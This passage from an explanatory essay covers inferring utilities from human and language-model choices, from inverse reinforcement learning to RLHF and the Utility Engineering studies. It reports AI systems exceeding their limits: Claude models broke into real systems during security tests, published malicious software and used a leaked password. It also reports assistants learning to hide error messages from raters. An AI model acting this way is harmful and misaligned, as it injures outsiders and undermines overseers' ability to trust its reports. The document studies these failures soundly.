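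Twelve people then tried to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags, with five attempts at each of nine landing sites. They crashed often, and their choices made more sense for a slower game. The researchers built an assistant that worked out where each button press would have taken the craft in that slower game, then steered it there in the real one. With the assistant, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

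This is good evidence that the assistant correctly inferred where players were trying to go, but it doesn't show that the players believed the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Slow reactions could also produce moves that suit a slower game. The assistant can help in all these cases, but a teacher would want to know whether to explain gravity or give the player more practice.

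### Learn the bias from data

The models so far contain biases that a researcher thought of in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the choice rule itself. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But an observer who assumes logit noise can't rule out that the student overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

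They trained a neural network to turn a map and a reward function into a policy, and assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar maps. The network could still learn that the agent wants the opposite of what it gets, as the theorem about unknown rationality implies. So they added one of two assumptions. In one method, the observer knows the agent's rewards on 7,000 of 8,000 maps. In the other, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the agent is close to optimal, so the network starts as a perfect planner and adjusts from there.

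The agents were all simulated. They included a perfect planner and five biased ones, such as a short-sighted planner and an overconfident one, each with and without logit noise. The researchers measured how much of the best possible reward someone could collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. Averaged over the six agents, the results were:

| How the observer gets the choice rule | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
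|---|---|---|
| Learns it, with rewards known on 7,000 maps | 87% | 92% |
| Learns it, starting from a perfect planner | 87% | 86% |
| Assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes logit choice | 75% | 85% |
| Learns it with neither assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Assumes near-perfect planning, and calculates it exactly instead of with a network | 96% | 48% |

Learning the rule was safer than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned imprecisely. For agents without noise, the observer did better by assuming a slightly wrong rule and calculating exactly than by learning the rule. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to reduce this loss. The extra assumptions would still be needed, since the observer who made neither assumption inferred almost worthless rewards.

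The network trained with neither assumption inferred worthless rewards but made the best predictions. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72 percent of the perfect planner's moves. The four network-based methods that had inferred useful rewards predicted between 60 and 64 percent. The first network's learned choice rule made up for its wrong rewards. Testing an estimate in a new environment can therefore expose wrong rewards only if the observer hasn't also let the choice rule adapt to them.

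### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods assume that the agent's way of choosing stays the same. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider agents that improve with experience, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. The person choosing the hundred lunches might also have been learning. If they took 30 apples in the first 50 lunches and 40 in the last 50, the whole record still gives the apple a utility of 0.85, but the last 50 alone give ln(40/10) ≈ 1.39.

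An observer's inferences depend on how the agent learns. Suppose the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify the best option by watching what the agent settles on, but may learn nothing about the other options. Someone who takes an apple every day meets this condition whether they love apples and dislike everything else or like all fruit equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general.

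The observer can learn more if the agent follows the logit rule throughout and its estimates of its own rewards gradually become correct. Such a person still takes a banana occasionally, and how often they do shows how much they like bananas. The observer can apply the logit formula to the whole record, because early mistakes make up a shrinking share of it. If the agent's errors shrink fast enough, the observer's average error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, so four times as many lunches would about halve it.

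The observer has to know the noise scale and assume that the person will eventually judge every option correctly, including the ones they seldom try. The researchers acknowledge that this ignores human limits. For example, someone who gave up on bananas after two overripe ones may never find out what a ripe one is like.

### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

People may also plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. They assumed that how far ahead a person looks doesn't change what that person wants. Their program learned one reward function and several planners that look different distances ahead, then estimated which planners best matched people's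 choices in each situation.

On data held out from training, the new method's top prediction was right 65 percent of the time for pedestrians and 72 percent for drivers, compared with 55 and 63 percent for the standard method. But a program that copied people's behaviour without inferring any rewards reached 69 and 79 percent. Rawat and Rust note that such imitation doesn't require assuming that people act well. An observer who only wants to predict similar behaviour may therefore do better without a utility function.

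Allowing for changes in foresight made little difference to the inferred rewards. Rewards from the new method and the standard one had a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from repeated runs of the new method had correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87 with one another, so switching methods changed the rewards only slightly more than rerunning the new method did.

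Kim and colleagues also looked for independent evidence that they had measured foresight. Pedestrians who reported more anxiety varied their inferred foresight less, but this could have been chance once the researchers allowed for how well people did the task. More impulsive drivers looked further ahead near other cars, while more impulsive pedestrians, if anything, looked less far ahead. A stronger test, which the researchers suggest, would be to put people under time pressure and see whether their inferred foresight gets shorter. (They also cite work from 2025 that infers what people pay attention to, or how skilled a demonstrator is.)

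### When the program and the judges agree

The studies of doughnuts, food trucks and sweets all compared a program's inferences with those of human observers. None checked either against a real person's wants, because the walkers were drawings and the choosers were imaginary. This was not a problem for Baker and colleagues or Jern and colleagues, who wanted to explain how people interpret one another's behavior. But Evans and colleagues wanted to find out what people value, and they relied on human observers being good at judging this in simple, familiar situations.

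Behaviour alone can't show how rational someone is, so the observer has to take an assumption about that from elsewhere. For everyday choices such as lunch, it is reasonable to use the assumptions people ordinarily make about each other. People get a lot of practice at guessing what others want, and they find out they were wrong when a present disappoints. Many people would also prefer a program that shares their assumptions to one that doesn't.

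But a program's judgements can also match people's because both contain the same mistakes. If everyone wrongly assumes that walkers take the shortest route to what they want, a program with that assumption will match their judgements very well. Baker and colleagues chose the noise level that best fitted the participants' ratings, and left out 5 of their original 78 walks because these didn't fit a rational walker. Both decisions make sense in a study of human judgement, but they make the study's high correlations weak evidence of how well the method would infer real walkers' beliefs and desires. Matching people's judgements can't always identify the right model either, since the simple rules about movement matched judgements of belief about as well as the full model did.

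Evans and colleagues called for alternatives to human judgement as a standard. Simulated agents are one alternative, because the researcher knows their utilities, but the researcher also chose their biases. Players with an assigned goal are another, but only for testing inferences about beliefs. To test inferences about utilities, the observer can watch what the agent does once its uncertainty is gone. Suppose the noodle shop reopens and the woman knows it. If she takes the long street and eats noodles, the probability that she prefers them rises from 81 percent to over 99 percent. If she takes the short street to the café, it falls to 36 percent.

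## Learn from people's comparisons

The observer could show the woman two walks and ask which she prefers, instead of watching her choose a street. AI companies do this on a large scale, asking people called raters which of two language model answers or two clips of a robot is better. The companies use these judgments to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any output, and then train the AI system to get high scores. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems trained with this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or with variants of it.

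The reward model is usually trained with the logit rule. If outputs x and y have total rewards G(x) and G(y), the probability that a rater prefers x is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(x) - G(y))}}$$

where β is 1 divided by the noise scale. Suppose β is 1 and the network currently scores x at 1.2 and y at 0.4, so it predicts that a rater will choose x with probability 0.69. Its loss on that verdict is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the rater actually chose, which is 0.37 for x and 1.17 for y. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all verdicts. If 70 raters in 100 choose x, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.85, the figure from the hundred lunches.

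In one respect, an observer can learn more from comparisons than from watching an agent. The agent's policy leaves one number undetermined for each state. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that if raters see everything and follow the logit rule, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every possible sequence of states, up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

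The company assumes that raters see what the system did, correctly predict what it will lead to, and would give the same verdict after thinking it over as they gave quickly.

### A missing error message

In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so the robot earned reward for appearing to grasp it.

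Lang and colleagues work out the consequences of such mistakes in an example with a software assistant. The assistant earns 1 for installing the drivers for a graphics card, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which subtracts a further 1 if the installation fails. Raters see only a log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant may have stopped there (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5).

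Suppose raters think these equally likely, so they value a log without CUDA at −2. An openly reported failure is worth −4, so hiding it looks better. The table compares the assistant's three policies in two cases. In this one, CUDA installs successfully half the time. In the other, it succeeds one time in ten, and raters are 90 percent sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers | Real value, even odds | How it looks | Real value, one chance in ten | How it looks |
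|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and report any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the CUDA installation has an even chance of succeeding, the assistant should try it and report any error, but it learns to hide errors. If the chance is one in ten, the assistant should stop, but it learns to try anyway, because a visible failure looks better than a suspicious gap in the log.

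Lang and colleagues define these two failures in terms of how far raters overestimate or underestimate a sequence. With G for its real total reward and G_obs for the total as it looks to them,

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad\qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with the best policy, if it looks better to raters and has a higher average E⁺. Hiding errors raises that average from 0 to 1.5. A policy shows *overjustification* if it lowers the average E⁻ but also earns less real reward. Attempting the hopeless installation lowers the average E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 but reduces the real reward by 3.5. Similarly, a doctoral student might spend a whole meeting proving how hard they worked last week and have no time left to plan the next week.

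Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best to raters but isn't, it must show at least one of these failures compared with a policy that is best but looks worse. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see. The assistant need not intend to deceive anyone, since training reinforces whatever raters prefer.

### If the company knows what raters believe

A company that knew how raters interpret a log could correct for it by treating each verdict as a comparison between two averages, each taken over everything the rater thinks might have happened. But it could learn only those averages from the verdicts. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. Suppose raters think suppression and no suppression are equally likely. Each is really worth 11 in total, but values of 1 without suppression and 21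 with it have the same average, so they would produce the same verdicts. A company that inferred values of 1 and 21 would train the assistant to suppress errors, even though it knew exactly what raters believed.

In other cases the correction works completely. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant whose log looks the same after a quiet, successful installation as after no attempt. In this example, any change to the rewards for individual steps that altered the totals of those two sequences would also change at least one verdict, so the verdicts determine all the totals.

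The researchers tried the correction on simulated raters in four cases where the ordinary method had learned the wrong policy. It found the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the verdicts had left the rewards ambiguous. They prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred totals when no ambiguity remains. If some does, a reward function that fits all the verdicts can lead to a worse policy than no correction.

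People reading a log don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré assume that raters notice features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole, and score a program by adding up the values of the features they think it has. Suppose a rater misses the security hole in a valid program and gives the program a score of 3. If the rater never notices a hole in any program, the scores are consistent with any value for holes, including a positive one. But if the rater spots the hole in another program that is otherwise the same and scores that program −7, a hole must be worth −10. A company that knows the rater missed the first hole can then correct the first program's score from 3 to −7.

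So raters can make mistakes as long as the company knows about those mistakes and the programs being judged *seem* to the raters to vary enough. Lang and Forré show that the company doesn't need an exact model of raters' beliefs either, if it has a more flexible model that can represent the true one and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building the flexible model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

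### What does a rater compare?

Even a rater who sees everything in a clip has to decide what makes one clip better than another. Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step it takes until it reaches its charger. In clip A it starts one step from the charger and walks two steps away. In clip B it starts six steps from the charger and walks two steps closer. Researchers have proposed three rules for how a rater might compare them:

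| What the rater compares | Clip A | Clip B | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward during the clip | −2 | −2 | Neither |
| Regret, the reward lost through bad moves | 4 | 0 | B |
| Summed reward plus expected future reward | −2 − 3 = −5 | −2 − 4 = −6 | A |

Summed reward is the usual assumption. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. When every action has a certain result, regret is

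$$V^{*}(s_0) - \Bigl(\sum_t r_t + V^{*}(s_T)\Bigr)$$

where V* is the most reward the robot could still collect from a state, s₀ is where the clip starts and s_T where it ends. In clip A the robot could have finished at a cost of 1, but will now pay at least 5, so its regret is 4. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed adding expected future reward to the summed reward, using whatever the rater expects, right or wrong.

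A rater asked which clip is "better" could reasonably pick B because the robot behaved well, or A because the robot ends up nearer the charger. Suppose raters also count expected future reward and follow the logit rule with β at 1, so 73 percent choose A. A company that assumes raters compare summed reward will infer that clip A earned 1 more than clip B, and therefore that each step away from the charger is worth 0.5 more than a step towards it. If most pairs were like this one, the robot would learn to walk away from its charger. Marklund and Van Roy point out that when the assumed rule is wrong, the inferred reward depends on which pairs raters see.

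If raters compare regret instead, 98 percent choose B, and a company that assumes summed reward will infer that a step towards the charger is worth 2 more than a step away. The robot may still reach the charger, but it has learned to value moving in a particular direction, so it will walk the wrong way if someone moves the charger to the other end of the corridor. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mistake.

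If people compare clips by summed reward, their choices between clips of equal length also can't reveal whether the same amount has been added to the reward for every step, as Knox and colleagues note. But if the reward for each step were 1 instead of −1, the robot would do best never to reach the charger. Assuming that people compare clips by regret avoids this problem, because such a change would alter which moves are mistakes.

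### Raters with false beliefs

The regret model assumes that raters know the best moves. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. A rater wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers clips in which it goes left. A company that knows the real grid and assumes the rater chooses by regret will infer a large reward at the left edge. If it instead assumes that the rater adds expected future reward to the reward in the clip, it can attribute the preference to a mistaken forecast.

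The program can separate the rater's forecast from the reward because clips show results as well as actions. Suppose two clips end in the same place, one after two steps and the other after four. The rater expects the same future after both clips, so that expectation cancels out and leaves a difference of 2 in summed reward. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters with the same goal but different beliefs about whether a robot could pass through walls. The program recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer when both clips ended in the same place.

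The table gives their conclusions about whether the company ends up with a suitable reward function, given unlimited comparisons. Where raters compare regret, the conclusions rest on the assumption that the company knows how the environment really works.

| What raters really compare | Company assumes summed reward | Company assumes regret | Company assumes reward plus expected future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
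| Summed reward | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Reward plus expected future reward | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Adding expected future reward is therefore the safest of the three assumptions, but it doesn't protect the company from raters who judge the robot's skill by a false map. It also requires raters to see everything in the clip that matters to them, so it wouldn't help with the hidden error messages.

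Evidence from real people favours regret over summed reward. Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van earns money for reaching a destination and loses it for hitting a sheep, then collected 1,812 verdicts from 50 of them. The average prediction loss was 0.57 under regret and 0.62 under summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. Regret typically gave a probability of about 57 percent to the verdict a person actually gave, and summed reward about 54 percent, so neither rule predicts single verdicts well. Regret led to a near-optimal policy more often when the set of verdicts was small, and both rules always did when it was large. The players had just learned the map and the payoffs, so the experiment is weak evidence about raters with false beliefs.

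Companies could also try to influence what raters compare, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test. They note that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn from than regret. They also note that the main method for training language models can be derived from either one. Knox and colleagues explain that the best-known applications to language models treat each comparison as covering a single step. But someone comparing two pieces of medical advice still has to guess what would happen to a patient who followed each one.

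If raters reward good means as well as good ends, a reward model can confuse the two. A chess player who only wants to win will usually prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. A system that learns to value captured queens for their own sake may take one even when doing so loses the game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which even slight confusion leads to very poor results once a system optimises the learned reward.

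### Give raters a second look

The logit rule treats a hasty judgment as a considered one plus random noise. Suppose 100 raters compare a confident but wrong answer with a hesitant but correct one, and 60 choose the confident answer. The rule then infers that the confident answer's utility is higher by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. If 30 of those 60 would switch after checking the facts, and nobody would switch the other way, the difference based on considered judgments is ln(30/70) ≈ −0.85. Hiring more raters would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but would not bring it closer to −0.85.

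There is some evidence that people would change some of their verdicts if they had more time. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people who had too little time or skill to check answers and programs into thinking the work was better than it was. The study doesn't show how many verdicts would change, and neither does the other work. Knox and colleagues analysed people's initial verdicts, Lang and colleagues and Marklund and Van Roy simulated their raters, and Lang and Forré's 2025 paper is theoretical. The closest comparison is with the Cornell students who revised their investment choices, but they were comparing two of their own answers, whereas a rater who looks again may discover a fact they had missed.

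Knox and colleagues let people answer "can't tell" and excluded those answers. A company could instead send those pairs to raters who have more time. It could also have raters review a random sample of all pairs more slowly, with complete logs. Lang and colleagues mention a similar proposal to combine a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information.

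They also suggest letting raters question the AI system about what it did. This helps only if its answers are accurate and cover both outputs. A system that pointed out the faults in only one output could sway raters, as the one-sided arguments did in Osnabrück.

A company that gives raters a second look should expect many of them to switch even if nothing is wrong. Someone who follows the logit rule and chooses x 70 percent of the time will change their answer 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). But the overall share choosing x would stay near 70 percent, so the company should check whether that share moves. To find out why it moves, the company can randomly assign raters to three groups and give one only more time, another the complete log, and the third an account of what happened afterwards. A shift with more time alone suggests that the first verdicts were hasty. If the share moves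 further with the complete log, raters had missed something, and if it moves further with the account, they had probably expected a different outcome.

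## Apply the inference to language models

A language model can also make the comparisons. Researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times without it remembering its last answer, and can change a single word between runs, which nobody could do with the person at the fruit counter. But a model that answers "A" has only written a letter, and the observer still has to work out what, if anything, it has chosen.

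### Five hundred outcomes

The best-known attempt to infer a language model's utility function comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". For each model, they took four steps:

1. They showed it two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".
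2. They asked ten times in that order and ten times with the outcomes swapped, and recorded how often it picked each outcome.
3. They repeated this for other pairs. There are 124,750 possible pairs, but by default they used only about 9,000, concentrating on outcomes whose estimated utilities were close.
4. They fitted utilities to these shares and tested them on pairs they had left out.

The fit assumes that an outcome's utility varies from answer to answer along a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

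$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

Here the two utilities vary independently, s is the standard deviation of the gap between them, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This resembles logit choice, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise. If a model picks the kayak over $10 in 17 answers out of 20, and both standard deviations are 0.5, the kayak's mean utility is about 0.73 higher than that of $10.

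Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92 percent of the left-out pairs for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared with 50 percent for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle like the hiring committee's, whereas a quarter would if coin tosses decided the comparisons. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

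The most troubling results came from comparing quantities, such as numbers of lives saved in different countries. The researchers fitted a curve for each good X, with N for the quantity:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

By this measure, GPT-4o's answers imply an exchange rate of about 10 American lives to one Japanese life, and a higher value for its own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American. Small changes in the answers can shift such rates substantially. If a is the same for both countries, a rate of 10 to 1 means the two values of b differ by a × ln 10. If a change of wording halved this gap, the rate would fall to about 3 to 1, though the same country would still come first.

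The good fit has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94 percent of left-out choices on average. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026.

### "No preference"

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that the ranking of nationalities came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

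Mazeika and colleagues found that when a model has no clear favourite, it often picks "A" every time, whichever outcome that is, or "B" every time. They interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into an even split, and the utilities then predict choices left out of the fitting much better.

This doesn't explain Khan and colleagues' result. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, its forced answers would also split evenly on average, and every exchange rate would be one to one. The model may have a slight preference that it reports only when forced to choose. Or it may have been trained to call all lives equal when the question allows that, in which case "No preference" is as much a product of the format as the ranking is.

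*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) found a similar dependence on format across 24 models. It compared the values models stated with the choices they made in described situations. Stated values agreed much better with forced choices when models could be neutral or abstain in stating their values. When models could also abstain from the choices, the correlation between stated values and choices fell to around zero or below, because the models were so often neutral.

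Averaging over both orders also has a cost when a model has a preference as well as a habit. Suppose it picks x over y in 9 answers out of 10 when x comes first, and in 5 out of 10 when x comes second. The average is 0.7, which gives x an advantage of 0.85 under the logit rule. But if we give the first position an advantage f of its own, as we did with the fruit at the front of the counter, and write a for x's advantage,

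$$a + f = \ln\frac{9}{1} \approx 2.20 \qquad\qquad a - f = \ln\frac{5}{5} = 0$$

so x's own advantage is 1.10. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) includes a term of this kind when inferring how a model weighs two results of running a hospital emergency department. It also checks the predictions against a rule that uses only the order.

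Other details of format also change a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions that people from 15 countries had already answered. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same across seven languages, and when the questions contained typing errors, were reworded or followed long software logs. These findings are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues, who changed the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues kept the forced choice between two outcomes in every variation, so their results show that the estimate is stable within that format.

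A model's choices can also change with the situation described, as people's do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a choice that included a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure, for example as a special treat, as when it suggested buying for practical reasons. Like Thoma's switch from coffee to tea before a meeting, this change need not be inconsistent.

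### What the model believes about the choice

A language model can't use a kayak, and its answer of "A" doesn't affect anyone's life. It may treat the question as a real choice, a hypothetical one or a test of whether it answers politely. Mazeika and colleagues' prompt also describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", so the model may be judging what else each observation implies. A model told that lives were saved in one country might infer something about a war there, and its answer would then depend on beliefs that nobody had measured.

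In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the beliefs separately. They gave four models medical cases, asked in one prompt how likely the patient was to have a condition, and asked in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then used the logit rule to infer how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness relative to avoiding a false alarm.

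Suppose a model is equally inclined to diagnose an illness or rule it out when it reports a 20 percent probability of illness. If L is the loss from each error, then 0.2 × L(missed illness) = 0.8 × L(false alarm), so a missed illness is 4 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the model reports 20 percent and acts on a probability of 10 percent, the true ratio is 9. Yamin and colleagues therefore tried other ways of asking for the probability, and their results changed little. They found the models' decisions substantially but imperfectly consistent. Every model had trouble describing the losses that best explained its own decisions, or adopting different losses on request.

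### A target that might be real

Beliefs matter most when a model's actions have done harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a company's database.

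To see what such an attack shows about a model's aims, suppose the model gets utility S from completing its task, loses utility H by harming a real outsider, and assigns probability p to the target being real. If it maximises expected utility and the attack would complete the task, it attacks when S > pH.

| Probability the model gives to the target being real | What an attack shows about H |
|---|---|
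| 0.01 | It is less than 100 times S |
| 0.05 | It is less than 20 times S |
| 0.5 | It is less than twice S |
| 1 | It is less than S |

In the top row, a very considerate model might still attack, while the model in the bottom row gives more weight to a puzzle than to its victims. Anthropic's first report, in July, attributed the attacks to a belief that the targets were simulated, because the models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. The September assessment withdrew that explanation and said that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

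The researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and those copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the software, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went outside the test environment just as often, in roughly 45 percent of replays.

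When they added a line explicitly stating that the connection was to the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the software. So the model seems to give some weight to avoiding harm to real outsiders. A model for which H is 1.5 times S would behave this way, because it would attack unless it thought the target was more than two-thirds likely to be real.

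A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. A fixed utility function can't easily explain this difference. Part of the behaviour looks like a tendency to continue whatever the model is already doing, which belongs in the choice rule rather than the utility function. Anthropic calls the faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

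Two of the other models did similar things with different beliefs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered the company. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it backed off in every replay, compared with 5.5 percent of unaltered replays. Inferring one utility function from all these break-ins would combine three different mistakes.

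### Answers with reasons, and behaviour at work

Mazeika and colleagues required models to answer with a single letter, so the utilities describe the models' immediate answers. Khan and colleagues tested whether writing out reasons makes a difference by having models compare 600 pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the average rating for three of the six pairs of values. The largest effect, for long-term against short-term thinking, was 0.77 on the researchers' normalised scale. Rating each cover letter separately instead of comparing two made a difference of at most 0.17.

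As with people's second thoughts, the change doesn't show which answer is better. Writing out reasons may correct a hasty answer, or it may lead a model to justify a worse one, as seems to have happened with Mythos 5.

A harder test is whether a model's stated preferences affect what it does. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other work won a competition. The outcome was one the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. A panel of other models, unaware of the outcomes, then judged which piece was better.

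| What the prompt changed | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort instead of none | 77% |
| "You are a world-class" essayist instead of "a skilled" one | 61% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 41% |

The 51 percent is indistinguishable from chance, and the other rows show that the models could have worked better or worse. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and then even a strong preference would give them no reason to try harder. The lower quality for harmful outcomes is some evidence against this, but training may have taught the models to hold back whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, whether or not they believe it. Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice on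 donations and their refusals but had little or no consistent effect on how well they did tasks.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 24 different sets of priorities, such as concern for the environment, and compared two sources of evidence about their preferences. The models answered 15 standard preference tests and played three games in which their own gain conflicted with the good of the group or the environment. From the games, the researchers inferred both what a model valued and how its choices were imperfect at the same time, for example because it looked only one step ahead or repeated its last move.

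Preferences inferred from the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games. But those inferred from one game helped predict play in the others, which is hard to explain if a model's choices depend only on the wording of the question.

### A new drug

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows an AI system's utility function and has seen everything it does in one setting may still be unable to predict what it will do in another. The paper assumes that the system maximises this utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions where it was trained, but that the observer doesn't know the system's model of why those effects occur.

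In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Two patients in five naturally have good blood pressure. Among them, A helps half and B helps all. The AI then moves to a clinic where everyone takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other three patients in five respond to either treatment once they take it. Two models of the world fit all the training data but disagree about them:

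| Patients helped | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| At the new clinic, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| At the new clinic, under the other | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose B, and one with the second will choose A. An observer can infer from the training data only that B will help between 40 and 100 percent of patients at the new clinic, and A between 20 and 80 percent. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

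More training data of the right kind would help. Suppose four patients in five naturally had good blood pressure and responded to the treatments in the same way. At the new clinic, B would then help at least 80 percent of all patients and A at most 40 + 20 = 60 percent, so the AI must choose B whichever model it has. Write z for the new condition, P(z) for how common it was in training, and E for average utility on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI has no further information about the patient and z is equally common under both treatments, the observer can rule out A when

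$$E[Y \mid B, z]\,P(z) \ >\ E[Y \mid A, z]\,P(z) + 1 - P(z)$$

Bellot and colleagues prove that if their general version of this condition fails for every alternative to A, then A is the better choice under some world model that fits the data. They also show that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are harmful or fair.

This is a problem for anyone who tests a model in simulations and then releases it. The tests are evidence about the model's later behaviour only to the extent that they included the conditions it later faces. Anthropic says that before the incidents it had never tested a model on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits.

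### Read the model's activations

Researchers can study a language model's internal activations as well as its choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs, called linear probes, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations as it read a description of that outcome alone. The probes did little better than chance in a small Llama model, but in a large one they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So the large model represents something like the ranking before it has two options to compare.

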